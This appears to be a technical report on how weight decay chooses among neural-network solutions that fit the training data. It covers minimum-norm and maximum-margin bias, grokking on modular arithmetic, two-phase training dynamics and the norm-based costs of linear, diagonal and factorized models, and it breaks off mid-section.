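# Weight decay as a selector among zero-loss solutions of neural networks

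## Many solutions with zero training loss, and what weight decay adds

Weight decay shrinks every adjustable number in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. Researchers introduced it to stop networks from fitting the noise in their data. When many settings of these numbers fit the training data equally well, weight decay also moves training toward the settings in which the numbers are small. Two settings that produce the same outputs on all the training data can produce different outputs on almost every other input, so weight decay can determine what the network does in use.

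A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. What it computes depends on its parameters (also "weights"), a long list of numbers for which the symbol θ stands here. Training starts from random values of θ and a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with the right output. The training loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones over all the examples. Gradient descent reduces this loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves θ a little the opposite way:

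θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

### More parameters than constraints

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) uses a small model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of parameters with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example exactly, but different pairs can give different outputs on other inputs. The pair (1, 1) adds the two inputs, (0, 2) ignores the first and doubles the second, and (−5, 7) multiplies the first by −5 and the second by 7 before adding them. Given the inputs 3 and 5, the three models return 8, 10 and 20.

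Larger networks have much more of this freedom. A zero-loss solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly, and the zero-loss set contains all such solutions for a given network and training set. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that if a network has n parameters and d training examples, with n larger than d, this set is in general a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Each example imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation normally removes one dimension, so a network with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 examples would keep 9,000 dimensions. (If the network has several outputs, each output of each example counts as an equation.) The theorem assumes a smooth network and may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. It doesn't guarantee that a zero-loss solution exists, but Cooper shows that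 one does for simple layered networks with a suitable activation function if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

A flat direction is one in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The two-parameter model has one, which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. In a deep network the zero-loss set usually curves, so moving in a straight line along a flat direction keeps the loss only approximately at zero.

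Under plain gradient descent, the starting point determines where along the flat direction the two-parameter model ends up. The gradient of the loss always changes w₁ and w₂ equally, so the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Musat started from (−1, 1), where the difference is −2, and the only zero-loss solution with that difference is (0, 2). Gradient descent on the loss alone would therefore produce the doubling rule from this starting point.

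### The update rule and the penalty

Weight decay adds a shrinking factor to the gradient step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

Each step of weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 in most of its experiments, so each step removed a thousandth of every parameter. With no gradient to oppose it, this decay would halve the parameters in about 700 steps. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) used λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0048 for a language model with about 930 million parameters, which gives a decay of about 0.05% per step at the peak.

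The same rule follows from adding a penalty to the loss. Let ‖θ‖ be the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and let training minimize

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The gradient of the penalty is λθ. Subtracting η times that from θ at every step gives the factor (1 − ηλ) again. The ½ cancels the 2 that differentiation produces. This report includes the ½ throughout, but Musat leaves it out, so the same λ gives a penalty gradient twice as large in that work. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the penalty and the update rule are equivalent, after rescaling by the learning rate, for standard stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the examples. They are not equivalent for Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Where they differ, "weight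 decay" here means the update rule.

The classic analysis is Krogh and Hertz's *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), which tries to explain a benefit that they credit Geoffrey Hinton with reporting in 1987. They described the zero-loss set as a valley in the error surface and observed that the training set "contains no information that can help us choose" among its points. For a linear network, they showed that weight decay exponentially shrinks toward zero the part of the weights that the examples leave undetermined, which would otherwise stay constant. Even an infinitesimal decay therefore leads to the minimum-norm solution, the zero-loss solution with the smallest parameter norm.

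Even a tiny weight decay term can select among zero-loss solutions, because L(θ) = 0 at all of them and only the penalty distinguishes their totals. The penalty ranks them by norm for any positive λ. In the two-parameter model, it is λ at (1, 1), 2λ at (0, 2) and 37λ at (−5, 7), so setting λ to a millionth shrinks the gaps but keeps the order. A smaller λ does make training slower, since the drift toward lower norm takes time on the order of 1/λ, and it makes the end point fit the data more closely. With squared error as the loss, the exact minimum of the penalized total is at w₁ = w₂ = 4/(4 + λ), which is 0.9975 for λ = 0.01, slightly below the value of 1 that gives exact addition.

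All this assumes that the network has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. The picture of a valley with a lowest-norm point therefore suits small training sets better than pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and the assumption usually fails. Apte notes that in pretraining, data points far outnumber weights, overfitting is unlikely, and weight decay helps mainly by making training more stable and lowering the final loss.

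### Small weights as a prior belief

Weight decay also has a probabilistic interpretation. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a distribution over parameter values that represents how plausible they are before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, explained that a quadratic penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, under which each parameter is probably near zero and larger values are increasingly implausible. The negative logarithm of prior times likelihood is the sum of a data term and a multiple of ‖θ‖², so minimizing it finds the most probable parameters. If L is half the sum of squared errors, λ is the variance of the noise in the data divided by the variance of the prior. Krogh and Hertz arrived at the same ratio by finding the λ that minimizes the expected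 error of a linear network trained on noisy targets.

Under this reading, the prior alone ranks the zero-loss solutions, because they all give the data the same likelihood. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) offers a related interpretation, in which the sum of squared weights measures the length of the message needed to transmit the weights under a Gaussian code.

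Neither reading shows that the preference is a good one. The prior is over parameters, and what it implies about functions depends on how the network maps parameters to functions. MacKay found that forcing all the weights in a network to decay at the same rate made the network's Bayesian score a much poorer guide to its test error. Krogh and Hertz showed that the minimum-norm choice is the best on average for their linear network. For nonlinear networks, they wrote that no general proof is possible, and suggested only that Ockham would probably have made the same choice.

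### Squared loss and cross-entropy

The account so far assumes a loss that can reach zero. Squared loss, the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right ones, is zero when they match. Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on cross-entropy instead. Such a network gives each class a score, and the loss depends on how far the score of the right class is ahead. With two classes and a lead of s, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−s)), which shrinks as the lead grows but stays above zero for any finite lead. A lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a lead of 5 gives 0.007, and a lead of 10 gives 0.00005.

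In a linear classifier, doubling all the weights doubles the right class's lead on every correctly classified example and changes no decision, so once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under plain gradient descent the norm of the weight vector grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges to the one with the largest margin for its norm. The margin is the lead of the right class on the worst training example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes maximum margin as playing the role in classification that minimum norm plays in linear regression. The two are closely related, because maximizing the margin at a fixed norm gives the same direction as minimizing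 the norm at a fixed margin.

Weight decay stops the growth, because eventually a further gain in the lead adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. Wei, Lee and colleagues proved in *Regularization Matters* (2018) that as λ goes to zero, the margin of the best solution under cross-entropy with this penalty, relative to its norm, approaches the largest possible value. Their theorem covers networks of any depth, provided that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Roughly, a small λ permits large weights, which make the loss depend almost entirely on the worst example, so the best solution is the one that does best on its worst example for a given norm. For cross-entropy, then, "zero-loss solution" means a setting of the parameters that classifies every training example correctly with a loss near zero.

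Soudry and colleagues' result also shows that gradient descent can favor small norms without weight decay. It does so on cross-entropy, and also on a linear model with squared loss if it starts from the origin. With cross-entropy, the effect is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold requires raising the number of steps to the tenth power. With squared loss, the effect depends on the starting point, as the doubling rule above illustrates.

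### Grokking and modular addition

Grokking is a rise in test performance long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues, who named it, reported a network that reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to reach the same accuracy on test examples.

Most later work studies it on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock. To add two numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97, one takes the remainder of their sum after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 400,000 parameters on a random part of such tables and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its digits or order, so it had to learn how the symbols relate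 from the equations alone. The task suits this subject because a network can reach zero loss in two very different ways that are easy to describe, by storing the training entries one by one or by computing the sum.

Weight decay clearly affects which zero-loss solution a network reaches, but researchers disagree about whether grokking requires it. Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most of the others. The small transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) did not grok modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularization. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the strength of the decay has to fall within a narrow range, with too much as harmful as too little. Yet the network in the million-step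 run on modular division grokked without weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, suggest that the type of loss partly explains the disagreement. They know of no case of grokking in regression without weight decay, whereas in classification gradient descent's own slow bias toward certain solutions can be enough.

### Inputs like and unlike the training data

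The entries that Power and colleagues kept back for testing are held-out inputs. The network did not train on them, but they come from the same distribution as the training data because both sets were drawn at random from one table. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data. For example, if the training set had included only sums whose first number was below 50, a sum beginning with 80 would be out of distribution.

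Good results on held-out data from the training distribution guarantee little about results under other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe other conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the lack of a guarantee as true by definition, since the training objective measures error only on data from the training distribution.

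A held-out test can thus detect a network that has only memorized its examples, but it cannot distinguish two rules that agree on the whole training distribution. Weight decay still favors one of them, and it may be the wrong one. In the two-parameter model, it leads to addition. If the person who supplied the example 1 + 1 = 2 had meant "double the second number", weight decay would have moved the model away from the right answer without changing the training loss. It therefore matters which zero-loss solution training with weight decay reaches, and what that solution does on inputs that the training data carry no information about.

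## How weight decay moves a network among zero-loss solutions

For a linear model, an exact formula describes the whole path of training under weight decay, including where it ends and how long it takes. Let the model multiply each input by a vector of weights w. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the right outputs in a vector y, so that the training loss is ‖Xw − y‖² and every zero-loss solution satisfies Xw = y. The algebra is simplest for gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t then stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the weights move with velocity

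dw/dt = −2Xᵀ(Xw − y) − λw

The term with X comes from the loss. Whatever the errors Xw − y are, multiplying them by Xᵀ gives a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the loss can push w only along combinations of those inputs. The directions perpendicular to every training input form the null space of the data, and these are the flat directions of a linear model. Only the decay term acts there. If n is the part of w that lies in the null space, then dn/dt = −λn, and

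n(t) = n(0) · exp(−λt)

In the remaining directions, both terms act. Let σ be the singular value of X for one such direction, which measures how strongly the data constrain it. The weight in that direction approaches its final value at the rate 2σ² + λ. That final value is the value that fits the data times 2σ²/(2σ² + λ), a factor close to 1 when λ is small. Boursier and colleagues derive the same solution with σ² in place of 2σ², which corresponds to multiplying the loss by ½.

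For small λ, training therefore ends very near the pseudo-inverse solution X⁺y, the only zero-loss solution with no null-space part. Any other zero-loss solution equals X⁺y plus a null-space vector at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras its norm is larger. X⁺y is thus the minimum-norm solution that Krogh and Hertz identified. The formula also shows that the part of w determined by the data settles in a time that hardly depends on λ, while the null-space part takes several multiples of 1/λ to disappear.

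### Addition from one example

The two-parameter model from the previous section, trained on 1 + 1 = 2, shows both speeds. Its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The sum w₁ + w₂ approaches 8/(4 + λ) at the rate 4 + λ, and the difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks toward zero at the rate λ. With λ = 0.01 and a start at (−1, 1), the formula gives this path:

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
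| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.99 | −1.96 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 2.00 | −0.99 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 |

The model moves almost at once to a point near (0, 2), where it fits its training example, and then moves slowly along the zero-loss line to (1, 1). In Musat's runs of this experiment, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

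The input (1, −1) lies in the null space, so the training example does not constrain the model's output for it. With weights (0, 2), the model returns −2 for this input, and with weights (1, 1) it returns 0. If the true rule is addition, 0 is correct, and the slow phase has fixed an error.

If the true rule is instead the doubling rule, y = 2x₂, every number in the table stays the same, but the right output for (1, −1) is −2. The model is correct at (0, 2), and the slow phase moves it away from that solution. As the model moves along the zero-loss line, its average squared error on inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution falls from 2 to 0 if the rule is addition, and rises from 0 to 2 if the rule is doubling.

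With two parameters, the norm can fall in only one direction along the zero-loss line, so Musat also trained a three-parameter model on 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, whose zero-loss set is a plane. From each of four starting points, the model first reached the plane and then moved straight toward (1, 1, 1). The formula predicts this because decay shrinks every null-space component by the same factor, which keeps the direction of movement constant.

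### A fast phase and a slow phase in nonlinear models

In a deep network the zero-loss set is curved, and no general formula gives the path. Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the loss L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² still goes through the same two phases when λ is very small.

In the fast phase, the network closely follows the path it would have taken without weight decay. Over any fixed stretch of time, the gap between the two paths shrinks to zero as λ goes to zero. The proof bounds the gap by a constant times λt·exp(ct), where c depends on how sharply the loss gradient changes. This bound is small for small λ and moderate t, but it grows with t and eventually becomes too large to be useful.

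To describe what happens later, Boursier and colleagues measure time in units of 1/λ, so that τ = λt. Let P(θ) be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that points along the zero-loss set at θ. As λ goes to zero, the path approaches the solution of

dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ

which starts from the point where training without decay would have ended. Mathematicians call such a motion a Riemannian gradient flow, meaning steepest descent for something that must stay on a curved surface. Here it descends the squared norm. Weight decay pulls the parameters straight toward the origin, and the loss cancels the part of that pull that would take them off the surface. At (0, 2) in the addition example, the pull is proportional to (0, −2), which is the sum of (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The loss resists (−1, −1), since that would lower both weights and break the fit. The part (1, −1) remains and moves the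 model toward (1, 1).

The theorem makes no statistical assumptions, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself imply any improvement on test data. They argue that it explains grokking because solutions with a lower norm often generalize better. The doubling rule shows why they need that premise.

### What the theorem assumes

The loss must have three continuous derivatives, and the third must be well-behaved. This excludes networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero and so have a kink. However, Boursier and colleagues saw the same two phases in a small ReLU network. The loss must also satisfy a technical condition that guarantees that a bounded path settles at a single point. This condition holds for polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and their finite combinations.

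Another assumption is that the network reaches a smooth surface of local minima, and that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction leaving that surface. Without that curvature, the loss might not keep the network near the surface as weight decay pulls it away. The assumption fails at degenerate points of some simple models, including those that Boursier and colleagues use for matrix completion, and they leave open how to treat such points. Musat offers some reassurance by proving that, for a sufficiently smooth network with enough parameters, the zero-loss set has no singular points for almost every choice of target outputs. However, real targets are often highly structured, so they could be among the exceptions.

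The theorem also requires that the parameters stay bounded when training without decay. Classification with cross-entropy violates this condition because the norm grows without limit, as in the result of Soudry and colleagues. The surface then lies "at infinity", as Boursier and colleagues put it, so the fast phase has no end point from which a slow phase could start. Weight decay keeps the norm finite for any positive λ, but the proof still fails because it compares the path with decay to the path without it, which diverges.

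The theorem is about gradient flow, which has no randomness. Earlier work that Boursier and colleagues review shows that the noise in stochastic gradient descent also causes drift along the zero-loss set. In practical training the two drifts can act together, and the theorem describes only the one from weight decay.

### Small decay is different from none

An arbitrarily small λ can change where training ends because the result depends on whether λ goes to zero before or after the training time t goes to infinity. In the addition example, the difference between the weights after the fast phase is close to −2·exp(−λt). If λ goes to zero first, the difference is −2 at every fixed t, so the model stays at (0, 2) however long it trains. If t goes to infinity first, the difference goes to zero for every positive λ, and letting λ shrink afterward leaves the model at (1, 1).

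A small enough λ therefore has no visible effect on a run of fixed length, but decay with any fixed positive λ determines the end point if the run is long enough. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with the case in which these two limits differ.

### Stationary points of the norm

The slow phase stops wherever the pull toward the origin has no component along the zero-loss surface. These points are called KKT points because they satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which identify candidate solutions of a constrained minimization problem. The minimum-norm solution is one of them, but there may be others. A winding surface can come close to the origin, recede, and come closer still somewhere else. A network that reaches the first of these close points stays there, because every small move along the surface raises the norm. The zero-loss set can also consist of separate pieces,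 and the slow flow never leaves the piece on which it starts.

Boursier and colleagues therefore prove only that, as λ goes to zero, the end points of training approach the set of KKT points. If the slow flow converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, they also prove that training with small decay ends near that minimum. This problem does not arise in linear regression, because the zero-loss set is flat and has only one KKT point, X⁺y. In deep networks, the initial weights can still influence the result by determining which part of the surface the fast phase reaches. Training may therefore never find the best solution of the penalized problem, which limits what follows from theorems about that solution, such as the margin theorem of Wei, Lee and colleagues in the previous section.

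### How the loss stays out of the way

Musat independently reached a very similar description by examining the loss gradient near the zero-loss set. The central result is that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set has absolute value at most a constant times the distance to the set. The gradient therefore becomes perpendicular to the set as the network approaches it.

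Musat illustrates this with the loss (y − x²)², where x and y are the parameters and the zero-loss set is the parabola y = x². A short calculation shows that at a point 0.1 from the parabola, along the perpendicular through (1, 1), the gradient is 2.2 degrees away from that perpendicular. At distance 0.01, it is 0.2 degrees away.

During the slow phase, the loss gradient has a negligible effect on the network's drift along the zero-loss set, even though it is about as large as the decay pull it opposes. Both are of order λ, but the network's distance from the set is also of order λ, so the part of the gradient that points along the set is only of order λ². The network stays close to the set because gradient flow never raises the total of loss and penalty. If the network starts on the set with parameters θ₀, its loss can therefore never exceed (λ/2)‖θ₀‖².

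To check the theory, Musat trained five two-layer networks on addition modulo 11, with squared loss and weak decay, and estimated at each step which direction along the zero-loss set lowered the norm fastest. Each estimate came from briefly training a copy of the network without decay until its loss was very low, then removing from the direction toward the origin every component that would change the outputs on the training data. The parameters' actual movement matched the estimated direction most closely during grokking. The experiment was small, with 128 hidden units per network and seven test pairs, because the estimate takes a lot of computation.

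Musat simulated a two-layer network for addition modulo 37 and, at every step, replaced the second layer with the smallest-norm one that fitted the training data. The training loss was therefore zero throughout, and only reducing the norm could drive changes in the first layer. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. That is about twice the 1,000 steps that weight decay alone would take to shrink a weight to 37% of its value at the chosen step size. In this simplified setting, lowering the norm was enough to produce delayed generalization.

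### From λ to a number of steps

Each training step advances time by the learning rate η, so the slow phase's natural unit of time, 1/λ, corresponds to 1/(ηλ) steps. If nothing opposes the decay, a weight shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps and to 5% after three times as many.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so one decay period, 1/(ηλ), lasts 5 million steps. The network had perfect training accuracy by a million steps, but its test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% only after roughly 10 million steps, or about two decay periods.

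### The kernel regime, the rich regime and the size of the initial weights

Lyu and colleagues also proved how the delay depends on the initial weights. They multiply a fixed starting point by a large factor α and let λ shrink as a power of 1/α. Their networks must be smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it, and must initially output zero for every input. Under these conditions a sharp transition occurs at a time of about

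(1/λ) · log α

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula has a simple origin. During the early part of training, decay shrinks the parameters approximately as α·exp(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. They fall from size α to ordinary size when t reaches (1/λ)·log α.

Until then the network is in the kernel regime. When the parameters are very large, a minute change in their direction changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit all its data while that direction barely changes. The output depends almost linearly on such a small change, so the network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the sensitivities of the output to each parameter at the start of training. The random initial weights determine these features, and training changes only how they are combined. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network approaches the maximum-margin classifier on these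 features, or the minimum-norm fit for regression.

Once the norm has fallen to ordinary size, the parameters must now change direction substantially to keep fitting the data, and the features change with them. In this rich regime, the network approaches a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the parameter norm while fitting the data (in classification, fitting them with a given margin). The transition is sharp relative to the time it takes to arrive. For any small constant c, if α is large enough, the kernel description holds up to (1 − c) times the transition time, and the network comes close to a KKT direction by (1 + c) times it.

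This result covers classification, which the theorem of Boursier and colleagues excludes. But it requires very large initial weights, and it guarantees only that the network is near a KKT point at some moment in the window, not that it stays there. The formula is also only a rough guide to finite runs. For a matrix-completion run with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it gives about 230,000 steps, but Lyu and colleagues observed the drop in test loss at around a million.

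Their work builds on *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images of digits and on film reviews, by combining large initial weights with small but nonzero decay. Liu and colleagues explained the delay by a "Goldilocks zone", a range of norms in which networks generalize well. A network that starts far above this zone under weak decay takes a long time to enter it. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that grokking depends on both the size of the initial weights and the decay, but objected to the explanation. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, so every classifier available inside the zone is also available outside it. The norm alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalizes, and explaining the delay requires showing how the norm affects the path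 of training.

The late phase can also do harm. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task with 32 training points for which the kernel solution matches the true rule and the later solution does not. The network first reached 100% test accuracy and then, after much longer training, dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. This effect, which they call misgrokking, is the classification counterpart of the doubling rule, except that here a held-out test reveals the damage.

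### How the delay varies with the strength of decay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to predict the delay from quantities that one can measure during training. If decay acts unopposed, the norm shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step. Falling from its value at memorization, ‖θ_mem‖, to its value after generalization, ‖θ_post‖, then takes

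(1/(ηλ)) · log(‖θ_mem‖/‖θ_post‖)

steps. Their law states that the delay between memorization and generalization is proportional to this number. (They write it with squared norms, which only changes the constant.)

The test used a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the possible input pairs, with η = 0.001 and ten runs at each weight decay strength.

| λ | 1/(ηλ) in steps | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm afterward |
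|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 500 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 200 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

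The failures at the two ends have different causes. At λ = 5.0, decay is so strong that the network never reaches the high-norm state in which it memorizes. At λ = 0.01, the network memorizes, but the runs stopped at 15,000 steps, less than a sixth of one decay period, when the squared norm had fallen by only a fifth. Truong and colleagues conclude that the regularization was too weak, but these runs may have been too short.

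The law fits well between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. The delay after memorization, calculated from the adjusted times that Truong and colleagues report, fell from about 12,100 steps to about 1,000. Unopposed decay between the measured norms would take about 9,700 and 1,100 steps, respectively. The step at which grokking occurs falls only sixfold over this tenfold range, but it includes the steps before memorization.

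The law predicts other results less well. Reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should lengthen training about tenfold, but the mean time to grok rose about 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to 100,350. The delay was also about 3.5 times as long on multiplication modulo 97 as on addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the higher norm at memorization, but the logarithm in the law is only about a fifth larger for multiplication, so the higher norm can explain at most a small part of the difference.

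Truong and colleagues' derivation also treats the loss gradient as zero throughout the decline, although a network that shrank all its weights uniformly would soon stop fitting its data. Their measurements show the gradient opposing the decay. The gap between the squared norm and its final value shrank by about 0.14% per step, whereas unopposed decay would have reduced the squared norm by 0.2%. They compare the measured rate with 0.1%, the rate for the norm itself, and infer that their optimizer, AdamW, speeds up the decline. The correct baseline for the squared norm is 0.2%, so the decline was slower than pure decay, as expected from the theorem of Boursier and colleagues.

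### Holding the norm fixed

Even a close match between falling norm and rising test accuracy leaves open which causes which. Some evidence suggests that the norm is a bystander. Golechha (2024), for example, observed grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was increasing. To test for causation, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm directly. (The two 2026 studies come from the same group, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.)

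In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the network's norm rose during memorization, then fell under weight decay to about 54.6, when the network grokked. The researchers then repeated the runs from the same starting points, but beginning at a step after memorization, they rescaled all the weight matrices after every step to keep their total norm constant. The median time to grok was 1,492 steps at a norm of 46.4, 4,077 at 54.6, 13,426 at 62.8, and 27,925 at 71.0. Over most of this range, the delay grows exponentially with the fixed norm.

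The networks in this experiment grokked at every norm that Truong and colleagues imposed, so grokking does not require a particular norm. A high norm delays grokking but does not prevent it. None of the runs held at a norm of 71.0 grokked within 20,000 steps, so stopping the experiment then would have made grokking seem impossible at that norm.

Repeatedly rescaling the weights to their natural norm of 54.6 caused essentially no delay in grokking, so the rescaling itself does not explain the delay. Changing the norm once and then releasing it had little effect, because training soon restored the norm. The effect of starting from unusually small weights disappeared in the same way. This is consistent with the findings on large initial weights, because the loss can raise a low norm quickly during memorization, whereas decay takes a time of order 1/λ to reduce a high one. The speed-up at low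 norms is weaker evidence, because stronger weight decay also produces both a low norm and early grokking. The effect also depends on the architecture and largely disappears in a transformer with normalization layers.

Weight decay multiplies all the weight matrices by a common factor, and rescaling them to a fixed norm undoes this almost exactly. The clamped networks therefore generalized with no net pull toward the origin, so the loss gradient must have moved them. This is possible under cross-entropy because the loss at a fixed norm keeps falling as the margin grows. Weight decay may thus speed up grokking both by moving the network along the zero-loss set and by reducing the norm to a level at which the loss gradient moves the network along that set faster.

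## Which functions have a small norm in linear and two-layer networks

Weight decay ranks zero-loss solutions by the size of their parameters, but only the function they compute matters when the network is used. The same function can need large parameters in one architecture but only small ones in another, so the same L2 penalty favors different functions in different networks.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, describe this preference with a representation cost. The cost of a function f is the smallest penalty at which the network can compute it:

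R(f) = the minimum of ½‖θ‖² over all θ for which the network computes f

Minimizing L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² over parameters then amounts to minimizing the loss plus λR(f) over functions. As λ goes to zero, the minimizers approach the functions with the smallest R among those that fit the data. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves the corresponding statement about parameters for two-layer ReLU networks. Weight decay therefore favors functions with small R, but training may still stop at a KKT point that does not have the smallest norm, as the previous section explained.

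### Diagonal networks and sparse weights

An ordinary linear model has one parameter per input, and its penalty is (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. A diagonal linear network computes exactly the same functions but builds each weight from two parameters, w = u² − v². To get a weight of 3, it can use u = √3 and v = 0, at a cost of u² + v² = 3. It can also use u = 2 and v = 1, which costs 5. In general u² + v² is at least |u² − v²|, with equality when u or v is zero. Summed over all the inputs, the smallest possible squared parameter norm is therefore

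|w₁| + |w₂| + … = ‖w‖₁

This is the L1 norm of the weights. It favors sparse solutions, in which most weights are exactly zero.

A single training example illustrates the difference from the L2 norm. Suppose the input (2, 1) should give the output 2, so 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The table compares three zero-loss solutions by their squared parameter norm in each architecture.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (0, 1) | Cost in the ordinary model | Cost in the diagonal network |
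|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Weight decay selects (0.8, 0.4) in the ordinary model and (1, 0) in the diagonal network. In this example, a unit of w₁ adds twice as much to the output as a unit of w₂. Every unit of weight adds the same amount to the L1 norm, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm puts all the weight on w₁. Each further unit of the same weight adds more to the squared L2 norm than the last, so the solution with the smallest L2 norm spreads the weight over both inputs.

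In the example 1 + 1 = 2 from the previous sections, the two inputs are equally strong, and addition, (1, 1), and the doubling rule, (0, 2), both have an L1 norm of 2. Weight decay would move an ordinary linear model from doubling to addition, but in a diagonal network it does not favor either rule.

Boursier and colleagues tested the preference for sparse weights by training a network on 12 points from a curve, with λ = 0.0001. The network could combine 61 features of a number x (a constant, 30 cosines and 30 sines), but the true curve used only three. By time 100 the network had fitted the points but predicted badly between them. By time 100,000 it had reached the solution with the smallest L1 norm, and its test error had disappeared. Twelve points cannot generally determine 61 weights, but they were enough here because the true weights were sparse, and minimizing the L1 norm is known to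 recover the sparsest solution when the features satisfy certain conditions.

### Factorized matrices and low rank

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a table from some of its entries. The simplest model has one parameter per entry. Weight decay sets every missing entry to zero in this model, because no training example affects that entry's parameter.

A factorized model instead writes the table as a product, M = UVᵀ, and trains U and V. Any matrix is a sum of components, each the product of one column and one row, with strengths called singular values. The rank is the number of components whose strength isn't zero. The cheapest way to produce a component of strength σ is to give U and V a factor of √σ each. The squares of these factors add up to 2σ, and half of that is σ. The cost of the matrix is therefore

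min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + … = ‖M‖∗

This sum, called the nuclear norm, is the L1 norm of the singular values, so it favors matrices with few components, just as the diagonal network favors few nonzero weights.

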